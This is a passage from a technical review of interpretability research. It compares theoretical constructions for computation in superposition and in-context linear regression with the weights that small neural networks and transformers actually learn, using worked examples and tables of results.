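Adler and colleagues began with the easiest case, in which each input belongs to exactly one AND. Their network had 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and a single output. They paired the inputs at random into eight ANDs and joined these with OR, so the target formula was true whenever both inputs of at least one pair were on. The 30,000 training examples had two to six inputs on, and about half were true. Each label was a single bit, so the training data did not list the pairs.

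The trained weights looked disordered until the researchers placed the two inputs of each pair side by side and kept only the neurons with positive output weights, which vote for "true". On those neurons, the two inputs of a pair had almost identical weights. The neurons where both weights were positive formed the pair's code:

| AND | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x3 AND x11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
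| x9 AND x13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x5 AND x12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

These neurons also had clearly negative biases, as the construction requires. But the weights varied in size, and the codes overlapped more than they should according to the theory. Three of the six neurons for (x3 AND x11) were also used for (x5 AND x12).

The formula can be recovered from the first-layer weights alone. Adler and colleagues took the absolute value of every weight and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated most closely with its own. This identified nearly every pair across many random formulas and network sizes, provided the network had enough training data to generalise. The result shows that training had found the pairs, but it is weak evidence for overlapping codes, because a network with a separate neuron for each AND would also pass this test.

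### Neurons that vote against

The construction has no counterpart to the neurons with negative output weights. Suppose only x3 and x4 are on, which makes the formula false. Both inputs have positive weights into neurons 0 and 4, so those neurons incorrectly push the output toward "true". Neuron 3 also has positive weights from x3 and x4, but its output weight is strongly negative, so it cancels their effect. When x3 and its true partner x11 are on, neuron 3 is mostly inactive, because its weights from those two inputs have opposite signs. Such neurons respond when one input of a pair is on without the other, roughly as an XOR would.

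The architecture partly explains why some neurons vote against "true". The network's output had no bias, so with only positive votes the score could never fall below 0, and the probability of "true" could never fall below one half. But a single neuron with a constant output and a negative vote would have solved that problem, and training produced several neurons that detect mismatches. In later experiments the output had a bias, and about half the neurons still voted against "true".

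That proportion depends on the training data. When 90% of the examples were true, very few neurons voted against. The proportion also fell when one hidden layer of 32 neurons computed three formulas at once. Only three neurons then voted against all three formulas, and the network still got all three answers right on 95% of test inputs.

For ANDs of four inputs, a typical neuron of this kind has a bias of 1 and weights of about −1, −1, −1 and 2. With all four inputs on, the total is 0 and the neuron is inactive. If one of the inputs with weight −1 is off, the total is 1 and the neuron lowers the output for that AND. It doesn't detect when the input with weight 2 is off, so other neurons have to. In a network with 32 neurons and four such ANDs, the positive codes formed during the first two passes through the data, but the error disappeared only later, as this pattern became common among the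 neurons that lower the output. These neurons, which the construction omits, were therefore essential to the circuit.

### Codes that follow the formula

Adler and colleagues counted how often the codes appeared, to check whether a few striking weight matrices were a coincidence. They trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on formulas with between 2 and 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs. With 64 neurons and four clauses, all four of a clause's inputs had positive weights on about 14 of the neurons that push the output toward "true". If half the neurons push that way and the weights' signs are random, the expected number is about two.

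They then changed the formula so that each clause contained one negated input, as in (x8 AND x17 AND x20 AND NOT x28). If the code computes the clause, the negated input should now have a negative weight on the clause's neurons. This pattern became as common as the all-positive one had been, while the all-positive pattern fell to about the level of chance. In one network with two such clauses, the probability of "true" was 0.9999 when x8, x17, x20 and an irrelevant input were on, and 0.0015 when x28 replaced the irrelevant input. This is the best evidence for the codes, because the signs changed in the way the theory implies.

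For a formula made of ORs joined by AND, such as (x3 OR x11) AND (x9 OR x12), Adler and colleagues expected the hidden neurons to compute the ORs and the output to combine them. Instead, the hidden neurons detected pairs with both inputs off and pushed the output toward false. The two approaches are logically equivalent, but a single ReLU neuron can't compute an OR of two bits, whereas ReLU(1 − x − y) is 1 when both bits are 0 and 0 otherwise. Counting neurons would have predicted the second approach. The shared codes were still present, but with negative weights.

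The codes also appeared in a task not stated as a formula. A network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons learned to report whether a string contained four ones in a row. Each possible position of the run had a code of about 13 neurons, and two codes shared between two and three neurons on average. To test how much of the computation the codes explain, Adler and colleagues wrote a rule that uses only the activations of the coding neurons and ignores all votes against. The rule was wrong on about 7% of inputs, compared with roughly 1% for the network. It also located every run of four ones correctly in 83% of cases, although the network was trained only to answer yes or no.

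### Sharing neurons without needing to

The network with 16 neurons and eight ANDs could have given each AND its own neuron, which would have removed all interference, so scarcity can't explain why the ANDs shared neurons. Adler and colleagues hypothesise that gradient descent is more likely to reach an overlapping code because there are far more overlapping codes than separate ones, and that it then can't easily leave. Shi and colleagues describe a related result by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed in simplified models that random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron even when each could have its own, and that some kinds of regularisation or noise then keep them there.

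Training doesn't always produce neurons shared between ANDs. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, studied the same kind of formula, an OR of ANDs in which each input appears only once. They trained a convex network, whose hidden neurons can only add to the output, on uniformly random inputs. Gradient methods converged to compact solutions in which each neuron lined up with a single AND, although many other networks fit the training data equally well. One plausible reason for the difference is that when no neuron can subtract from the output, nothing can cancel the false contributions of shared neurons. The input distributions also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

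Sharing neurons between clauses can reduce accuracy when neurons are scarce. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained a network with eight hidden neurons on eight clauses of four inputs each, with no input in more than one clause. Eight neurons are enough for an exact solution, with one neuron per clause, but training did not find it. The network reached only 78.7% accuracy, and only about half the clauses had clear codes. Kong and colleagues then split every neuron in two, divided its incoming connections between the halves so that the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each clause's connections together, and to 88.7% when they divided the connections at random.

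### Where the error begins

In Adler and colleagues' experiments with 32 inputs, training error first appeared at all three widths when there were roughly as many clauses as hidden neurons. By that point, a clause's code had fewer than about two neurons on average, and the error grew with the number of clauses that had no code.

They explain this with a packing estimate. Suppose there are j neurons, ℓ inputs and k clauses. About half the neurons vote for "true", and about half of their weights are positive, which makes jℓ/4 positive weights. Each neuron in a code uses four of them, so a clause can have about

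jℓ / (16k)

neurons in its code. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses this gives 2, and the trained network had almost exactly 2.

By this formula, the average code size falls to 2 when k = jℓ/32, so the number of clauses at that point matches the number of neurons only because there were 32 inputs. With 64 inputs, the same reasoning predicts that errors would begin at twice as many clauses as neurons. Adler and colleagues kept the number of inputs fixed, so they did not test this. They did observe that networks handle many more clauses when each clause has only two inputs.

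The estimate is also not a strict limit, because it ignores positive weights that serve several clauses. With 32 inputs and 64 clauses, it gives j/32 neurons per clause, the same as random signs would give, and the trained networks did slightly better than that.

These results can't be compared directly with Adler and Shavit's n²/log n bound. For n = 32, n²/log₂ n is about 200, well above the 32 clauses where error began, but the bound omits a constant factor. It also applies to networks that output every AND separately, while these networks output one bit.

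A direct count for the actual task is more useful. There are 35,960 possible clauses of four inputs out of 32, so specifying a formula with 32 clauses takes about 370 bits. The network with 32 hidden neurons has 1,089 weights and biases, so it would need to store only about a third of a bit in each. This count therefore gives no reason to expect training to fail at that size. However, 32 neurons may still not be enough, because a network may have enough parameters to specify a formula without being able to compute it.

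The sampling also made the task demanding, because every false example had three of the four inputs of some clause on, and the network had to reject these near misses. Each input also belonged to more clauses as the formula grew, reaching an average of four at 32 clauses. Adler and Shavit's rule, taken literally at this size, would reserve these codes for inputs that appear in at most two. The experiments thus show the limits of one learned strategy under one training setup, not the capacity of the architecture.

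### Two ways to recognise a name

*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* (Rick and Kyle, 2026) compares a hand-built code with a trained network of the same size. The network receives a first name and a last name and reports whether they belong to the same famous athlete. The experiment used eight athletes, and no name appeared twice.

The first network has six neurons, each with a list of four athletes. A neuron has a weight of 1 from each first and last name on its list and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 when both input names are on the list. Each athlete is on three lists, and any two athletes share at most two. The network adds the neurons' outputs and subtracts 2.5, so "Peyton Manning" scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while "Peyton Ruth" scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The lists come from numbering the athletes in binary. Each neuron lists the athletes whose numbers have a particular value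 at a particular digit, so 64 athletes would need only 12 neurons.

When Rick and Kyle trained a six-neuron network on the task, the activations of a couple of its neurons counted as evidence for true pairs in this way. The other neurons worked in twos, using a method the researchers had not expected. Each first name has a score, and the matching last name has the opposite score. If Peyton is +2, Manning is −2 and Ruth is −1, then "Peyton Manning" adds up to 0 and "Peyton Ruth" to 1. One neuron computes ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s), where s is the sum, and a positive output from either counts as evidence against the pair. Both output zero only if the scores cancel. The same method had already appeared in Adler and colleagues' network, where neurons that count against a pair have weights of opposite signs from its two inputs.

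Two such neurons can solve the whole task, for any number of athletes. But as the number of athletes grows, the scores have to spread over a wider range or sit closer together. The table compares the two methods with a network that has one neuron per athlete. It gives the smallest squared weight norm at which each design reaches a margin of 1, calculated with evenly spaced scores and without counting the output bias:

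| Method | Neurons, 8 athletes | Squared norm, 8 athletes | Neurons, 64 athletes | Squared norm, 64 athletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per athlete | 8 | 55 | 64 | 443 |
| Voting | 6 | 72 | 12 | 387 |
| Cancelling scores | 2 | 73 | 2 | 1,672 |

The design with the fewest neurons has the largest norm in both cases. For eight athletes, voting and cancelling have almost the same norm, which is at least consistent with a trained network that mixes them. For 64 athletes, cancelling has by far the largest norm, much as a single frequency is a poor choice for modular addition with a large modulus.

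The two-neuron solution is also hard to reach by training. Rick and Kyle trained two-neuron networks using a "leaky" ReLU, which lets through a small fraction of each negative value. Training found the solution reliably when the networks' scores started out negative. From other starting points it needed help, such as a schedule that lowered the learning rate aggressively or the noise from training on small batches. Once reached, the solution was fairly stable. Randomly changing every parameter by about 10% reduced accuracy, but further training restored it.

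Another drawback of cancelling is that all true pairs give the same result, so later layers could not tell which athlete the network had recognised. The task doesn't penalise this. Rick and Kyle suggest that networks that need this information may rely more on voting, but they have not yet tested the idea.

Adler and Shavit's codes are unusual in this literature because the construction came first and researchers then found its main idea in trained networks. The construction correctly predicted part of the algorithm, but not the votes against or the sizes of the weights. It is less clear why training finds the codes. Adler and Shavit designed them to save neurons, but in trained networks the codes are clearest when neurons are plentiful and fade towards chance when neurons are scarce, so a shortage of neurons can't be what leads training to them.

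## One hundred ReLU functions on fifty neurons: the loss decides

Adler and colleagues' networks shared neurons between ANDs even when there were enough neurons to compute each AND separately. With 100 functions and 50 neurons, a network can't give every function its own neuron. Researchers first thought that a network had learned to share neurons on such a task, then found that it probably hadn't. A year later, they got a network to share neurons by changing one exponent in the loss.

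### An apparent success

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues designed the task in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test a method for splitting a network's weights into meaningful parts. Each of the 100 inputs is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The target for input xᵢ is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), and the loss is the squared error.

The network stores the inputs along 100 fixed random directions in a vector of 1,000 numbers. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads this vector, and a residual connection adds the layer's output to the vector. The network then reads each answer along the same direction as the corresponding input. Since the residual connection already carries xᵢ, the neurons should only have to supply ReLU(xᵢ).

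A simple strategy is to give 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignore the rest. When an ignored input is on, it is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so its average squared error is

½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667.

The other half of the functions have no error, which brings the average to 0.0833. (This is the loss per feature, meaning the mean squared error divided by the probability that an input is on.)

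The trained network did better, with a loss of about 0.06. It seemed to treat all 100 inputs alike, and it spread each function over several neurons. The decomposition method found a separate component of the weights for each function. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, and they called it "compressed computation" instead.

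### The mixing term

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. Random directions are only approximately at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two of them is typically about 0.03, so each input leaks slightly into the other 99 outputs. If G is the matrix of all these dot products, the residual connection delivers Gx instead of x. The neurons have to supply the rest of the target:

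y = x + ReLU(x) − Gx = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − G.

The matrix M mixes other inputs into each target. To measure its effect, Bhagat and colleagues removed the residual connection and trained a plain one-layer network directly on y. That network reproduced the original results, and a random symmetric M gave almost the same loss. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. As they increased the size of M from zero, the loss fell steadily at first and later rose.

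Braun and colleagues had considered whether the residual connection merely helped training. If so, a network trained with the mixing term should keep its advantage after the term is removed. When Bhagat and colleagues continued training such a network with M = 0, its loss immediately rose to at least the level of the simple strategy. An earlier version of the work, posted in June 2025, gives the figure of 0.06 for the original network and explains the puzzle about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, which hid how much worse the sparse solution does on dense inputs.

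### What squared error allows

The clean task offered nothing to gain because the network's 100 outputs are weighted sums of only 50 neuron activations, so every possible output lies in the same 50-dimensional subspace. The targets vary independently and equally in all 100 dimensions. Whatever the weights, about half of the targets' average squared length lies outside the subspace, where the network can't reproduce it.

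The only saving comes from the targets' shared positive average, which a single direction can capture. If each input is on with probability p, the lowest possible loss per feature is therefore

1/12 − p/32.

For p = 0.02 this is 0.0827, less than 1% below the loss of the simple strategy. Computing half the functions exactly and ignoring the other half is almost optimal for squared error.

The mixing term changes this calculation because the targets no longer vary equally in every direction. The neurons must supply ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 term is a scaled copy of the input. In some directions the residual connection adds too much of x, which covers part of that term. The neurons can then be used mainly for the directions where the residual connection adds too little. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the lowest possible loss falls to about 0.057, close to the 0.06 that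 the trained network reached.

The trained weights fit this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 or so directions in which M adds to the target. They also built weights from M alone, without training, and these achieved a loss below 0.0833 over a range of sizes of M. But their loss was higher than the trained network's, and the trained circuit is still partly unexplained.

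The limit on squared error depends on the readout being linear and every error having equal weight. Elhage and colleagues found superposition in networks trained with squared error, but those networks applied a ReLU after the readout, so their outputs weren't confined to a subspace. Newgas's networks for the universal AND had a linear readout, but their loss gave extra weight to the rare cases in which an output should be 1.

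### Why a higher power favours sharing

In a comment on the June 2025 post, Lucius Bushnaq, one of Braun's co-authors, suggested using a loss that punishes large errors more. The smallest version of the problem, with two functions and one neuron, shows the effect. Suppose only one input is on at a time and its value is 1. The neuron can compute ReLU(x₁) and ignore x₂, or compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and send half the result to each output.

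| | Errors when x₁ is on | Errors when x₂ is on | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron serves x₁ only | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron serves both | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 1 | ¼ |

Sharing replaces one error of 1 with four errors of ½. The total squared error is 1 either way, but the total fourth-power error falls from 1 to ¼. With exponent q, the shared solution's total error is 4 × (½)^q, which is less than 1 whenever q is above 2 (for example, 0.71 at q = 2.5).

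The tie at q = 2 leaves open which solution training will find with squared error. Inputs that are on together can break the tie, and so can the path training takes from its random starting weights.

### The learned code

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea on the clean task. The network had 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, 100 outputs and no residual connection, so there was no mixing term to exploit. Each input was on with probability 0.02, so on average two were on at a time.

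With squared error, the network learned half the functions almost perfectly and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. To measure how unevenly the error was spread, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided its standard deviation across functions by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the functions have no error and the rest all have the same error. Squared error gave 0.999. The other exponents they tried (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8) all gave between 0.028 and 0.046.

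The network trained on fourth powers learned a code for each input, consisting of five to seven neurons. Each input had large positive weights, around 0.34, to the neurons in its code and slightly negative weights, around −0.02, to all the others. Each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. When one input is on and positive, the neurons in its code become active and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. The readout then identifies the input whose code matches the active neurons.

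A swap test confirmed that the set of active neurons identifies the feature. For every pair of inputs whose codes had the same length, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one input produced and placed them on the neurons of the other input's code. The largest output always belonged to the input whose neurons received the activations.

The readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them. Because the codes overlap, some activity leaks into the wrong outputs. The network limits this leakage by scaling its outputs down, so an input of 1 gives an output of about 0.81 instead of 1.

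By the subspace argument, the sum of the squares of these errors can't be smaller than it is for the simple strategy. When one input is 1, the error on its own output is 0.19, so the other 99 outputs must have a root-mean-square error of at least about 0.07. The loss is low because it raises errors to the fourth power, so errors this small add very little to it.

### Rebuilding the network from three numbers

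To check this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt the network using only its list of codes and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the readout. They also replaced the learned codes with designed ones that used five neurons per feature. The table gives the fourth-power loss of each version as a multiple of the trained network's loss.

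| Network | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Learned codes, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codes, neurons used equally, small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Designed codes, neurons used unequally, small overlaps | 1.36 |
| Designed codes, neurons used equally, overlaps left to chance | 1.67 |
| Designed codes, neurons used unequally, overlaps left to chance | 1.90 |
| Half the functions exact, a constant offset for the rest | 26 |
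| Half the functions exact, the rest ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

So the three numbers account for most of the network's performance. The particular codes hardly matter, as long as they overlap little and use the neurons evenly.

The remaining 13% comes from the individual weights and the readout. Neurons that belong to more codes tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the large weights. But the best-fitting weights vary almost as much in a designed code that uses every neuron equally, so compensating for uneven use can't be the whole explanation.

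When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim restored the random directions in 1,000 dimensions, still without the residual connection, the network learned the same kind of code. In a larger network, with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, the error was again spread fairly evenly, but they did not check whether it used the same code.

### How closely theory had described the code

Hänni and colleagues' construction for the universal AND also connects each input to a sparse random set of neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think their own network seems to have learned such a code through training, but they call the match suggestive rather than exact.

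The tasks differ, because the construction computes ANDs of binary inputs and the network computes ReLUs of continuous ones. The learned codes also vary less in size than random codes would. If each input were connected to each neuron independently with probability 0.11, the average code would have 5.5 neurons, as in the trained network, but about half of the codes would have fewer than five or more than seven, whereas all the trained codes have five to seven. The readouts also differ, because the construction only averages neurons, while a pseudoinverse can also subtract them.

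The theory could not have predicted five to seven neurons per feature either, because the construction's formula for the connection probability applies only to much larger networks.

This task also cannot distinguish Hänni and colleagues' proposal from Adler and Shavit's, which assigns a code to each output instead of each input. Each output in this task depends on a single input, so the two arrangements are the same.

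### A network that resembles a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in the concurrent paper *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, found a similar code with a different task and loss. A small ReLU network receives the sum of k token vectors, each multiplied by a random positive number. It must give these k tokens equal probability and every other token in a much larger vocabulary zero probability. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the target and becomes very large if a correct token gets almost no probability.

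A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. Each possible item is assigned a few positions in a row of bits, and adding an item switches its bits on. An item counts as being in the set if all its bits are on. This test never misses an item that was added, but it occasionally accepts one that wasn't, because other items have switched on all its bits.

In Gibson's construction, neurons serve as the bits. The hidden layer gives the same value to every neuron that belongs to at least one input token, which removes the effect of the random multipliers. The readout then gives the highest score to tokens whose neurons are all on.

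The trained network's input weights formed two separate clusters, which assigned each token a sparse set of neurons. The output weights had exactly the same pattern. The network's rare mistakes were also the kind a Bloom filter makes. When the input tokens' neurons together covered all of another token's neurons, the network gave that token about the same probability as the correct ones. It gave much less to tokens with one neuron uncovered.

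The explanation is incomplete, because the network gives the correct tokens more equal probabilities than Gibson's account of its weights predicts. Gibson also points out that there is no evidence of Bloom filters in large language models.

### Wider networks and untrained codes

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared the two losses in small networks with 50 to 400 neurons. One measure is the limit on how many features can be on at once while some linear rule can still reliably detect the hardest one. In networks with twice as many features as neurons, a limit of 4.5 means a linear rule can do this with up to four features on.

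| Neurons | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

Training with squared error did badly at every width, so the effect of the loss isn't limited to 50 neurons. But an untrained random code achieved most of what training with the fourth-power loss did, and the trained code's advantage shrank from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Borobia and colleagues could not tell whether the advantage shrank because of a real limit or because the larger networks were trained too little. The measure is also for the worst case, so typical inputs may be easier to read.

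On the 100-function task, the network could have used a construction based on shared codes under either loss, but training found such a code only when the loss rewarded it. The number of neurons and the target functions were the same in both cases, so neither could have predicted the difference. The lowest loss did predict it, once the loss was defined to include the exponent. Bushnaq's suggestion came a year before the experiment, and Hänni and colleagues had already described the general form of the code, but neither predicted the code's length, its regularity or the individual weights.

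## Linear regression from examples in the prompt: hand-set weights and trained weights compared

For one small transformer, researchers wrote down the weights in advance, and training then found the same weights apart from a change of scale.

In the linear regression task, each prompt contains n examples followed by a query. Each example pairs an input x (a list of d numbers) with a label y, and the query is an input without a label. The network has to predict the query's label. Every label in a prompt is the dot product w·x, where w is a hidden list of coefficients. Each prompt uses a new w, so the network can't store the rule in its weights. It has to infer the rule from the examples while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

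### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Each position weights the values at other positions by their raw matching scores and adds them up. Each example's x and y share one token, and the query's token has a 0 in place of y.

Suppose someone fitted w to the examples by gradient descent, starting from w = 0 and lowering

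½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The gradient at w = 0 is −Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step of size η therefore gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, which predicts

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query).

Linear attention computes the same sum if the matching score is xᵢ · x_query and the value is ηyᵢ. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.2, the two calculations are:

- Gradient descent: w = 0.2 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.
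- Attention: the scores are 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6, so the output is 0.2 × (2·3 + 4·6) = 6.

The hidden rule is y = 2x, so 6 is correct, but the layer predicts it only because the step size suits this prompt. If the second example were (3, 6), the same layer would predict 12.

More layers can take more steps if each layer also subtracts its predictions from the examples' labels. With a step size of 0.1, the first layer predicts 3 and reduces the labels to 1 and 2. The second layer adds 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5, and later layers move it closer to 6.

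### Comparing the trained weights

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues set the weights of one such layer by hand, fitting only the step size, and trained another from random weights. In most experiments, each prompt had ten examples, each with an input of ten numbers.

On 10,000 new tasks, they measured the difference between the two layers' predictions. They also compared the coefficients each layer had implicitly estimated, which they obtained by differentiating its prediction with respect to the query. The two layers had the same loss and almost identical coefficients.

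The match also held on unusual inputs. The errors of both layers grew in the same way when the inputs or the hidden coefficients were larger than in training. The errors also fell together when each layer was applied up to 50 times in a row, with its updates reduced by a quarter.

Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights directly. Only two matrix products affect the output, one for the scores and one for the values. Scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, as with the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron. After they corrected for this, the trained matrices visibly matched the hand-set ones. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either.

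Deeper networks did better than the construction. A network that applied one trained layer twice had a lower loss than two steps of plain gradient descent. To account for this, von Oswald and colleagues proposed a variant called GD++, which also changes the inputs at each step:

x ← x − γ Σ xᵢ(xᵢ · x).

This transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so a single step size works better across all directions. It changes a curvature of λ in the regression loss to λ(1 − γλ)². With 25 examples per prompt, curvatures across 10,000 tasks ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, a factor of about 80. Using the γ read from a trained network, 0.099, reduces that to a factor of about 16.

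GD++ matched the repeated layer in both behaviour and weights. It also matched the behaviour of a network with five separate layers, after the researchers fitted a step size and a γ for each layer. But averaging that network's weights with the constructed ones raised the loss, so the match in weights is unconfirmed in this case.

The number of layers doesn't always equal the number of steps. When x and y arrived in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one step, apparently because the first layer copied each y next to its x.

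### Why one step is the best a single layer can do

Three papers from 2023 explain the single-layer result. In all of them, the optimal network is the one with the lowest expected squared error over random prompts.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assume that the inputs and coefficients are independent standard normal numbers and that the labels contain normal noise. Their proof for a single head of linear attention has two main steps:

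1. The best possible estimate of w comes from ridge regression, a form of least squares that allows for noise by keeping the coefficients small. The layer's loss is a constant plus the expected squared distance between its own estimate and this one. The layer can't reach zero distance, because ridge regression inverts a matrix and the layer only adds up products.
2. Rotating all the inputs, or flipping the sign of all the labels, leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged. Because of these symmetries, replacing the ridge estimate with η Σ yᵢxᵢ, for the right η, changes the loss only by a constant. The layer can match this new target exactly, so every global minimum does.

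*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the best step size for labels without noise. In the units used above, it is 1/(n + d + 1) for standard normal inputs. For two examples with one number each, that is ¼, so an optimal layer would output 7.5 in the worked example instead of 6. Averaged over prompts, its squared error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error from always predicting 0. With 40 examples and 20 numbers per input, that ratio is still 34%, while least squares would make no error, so one step is a poor solution to the task even though it is the best this architecture can do.

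If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the optimal layer rescales each direction, roughly dividing by its variance. This is called preconditioned gradient descent. How the labels are generated affects the algorithm less. Mahankali and colleagues prove that even when a random neural network generates the labels, the optimum is still one step of gradient descent for linear regression, because the layer cannot use the nonlinear structure.

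The multiplication experiments showed that training can miss a solution with a much lower loss. But Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) prove in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that, for a single linear-attention layer, gradient flow on the expected loss reaches the global minimum if the initial weights are small and have a particular balanced structure. They leave other starting points open.

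Their formula also predicts that the estimate of w will be about four times too large if the inputs in a long test prompt are twice as spread out as in training, because the layer's rescaling stays fixed after training.

These proofs are possible because the training loss defines the optimum and the architecture allows few alternatives. The layer's prediction is linear in the query and depends on the examples only through sums of products of pairs of their entries. For standard normal inputs, symmetry determines everything except the step size. By contrast, Chiang and Cholak's parity transformer was optimal in its number of layers, which training does not minimise.

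The guarantees are weaker for networks with several layers. Ahn and colleagues show that weights of the GD++ form can bring the gradient of the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but other weights can do so too. In their experiments, three-layer networks approached the predicted form, with a loss close to 0.

Two papers show why matching an algorithm's error isn't enough to show that a network runs that algorithm. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs two steps of gradient descent for fitting a line. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports a trained linear-attention network with about the same error as four steps, although the network seems too simple to carry out four steps using that construction. The best slope can be computed directly, as the covariance of x and y divided by the variance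 of x, so the network may not be taking steps.

### Softmax attention

Most transformers keep the softmax. In the worked example, the softmax turns the scores of 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. The layer therefore returns an average of the labels, 3.9, but the construction needs a weighted sum.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match a step of gradient descent, but two heads came much closer when one output was subtracted from the other. When an example's score s is small, eˢ is about 1 + s, so each head gives every example about the same weight, plus a small amount that depends on the example's score. The subtraction removes most of the shared weight. The trained weights produced this cancellation, although the layer still did slightly worse than gradient descent.

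*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that softmax layers with suitable weights can carry out exact steps of rescaled gradient descent. The theorem is about classification, so it doesn't establish what softmax layers learn for linear regression.

### Faster methods in deeper networks

The evidence against plain gradient descent is strongest in deeper networks. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on prompts of up to 40 examples, with inputs of 20 numbers. They fitted a new readout after each layer to see how the prediction developed, then compared these predictions with those of gradient descent and the iterative Newton method.

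Newton's method estimates the inverse of the matrix S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ by repeating M ← 2M − MSM, and predicts with w = M Σ yᵢxᵢ. In the worked example S is just 5. Starting from M = 0.1, each Newton update squares the remaining relative error, while each step of gradient descent only halves it:

| Updates after a first prediction of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.625 | 5.813 |
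| Iterative Newton | 4.5 | 5.625 | 5.977 | 5.9999 |

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton updates. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. In another test, half the input directions had 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still performed like 21 Newton updates, as it had when the inputs varied equally in all directions.

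Fu and colleagues also construct a transformer that carries out k Newton updates in k + 8 layers. With 12 layers it would perform only four updates, so this construction can't be the circuit that training found. They don't claim that the trained network runs Newton's method specifically, because BFGS, another method that uses curvature, fitted similarly. Their evidence comes from comparing predictions, not from changing intermediate quantities inside the network.

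The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because GD++ already corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues cite later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method. Newton's method also doesn't require softmax attention. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two layers of linear attention can carry out one Newton update for inverting a matrix.

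### Do language models do anything similar?

The networks above were all trained only on regression prompts, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that language models also learn from examples in the prompt by a kind of implicit fine-tuning, and reported that this behaves similarly to explicit fine-tuning on real tasks.

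Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, dispute this. They point out that the existence of weights that carry out gradient descent doesn't show that training on text produces them. They also tested the claim on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and raised three objections:

- **Sparsity.** At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in von Oswald and colleagues' query and key matrices would be zero, and the real matrices are much denser. This is weak evidence, because a change of basis can make the same construction dense.
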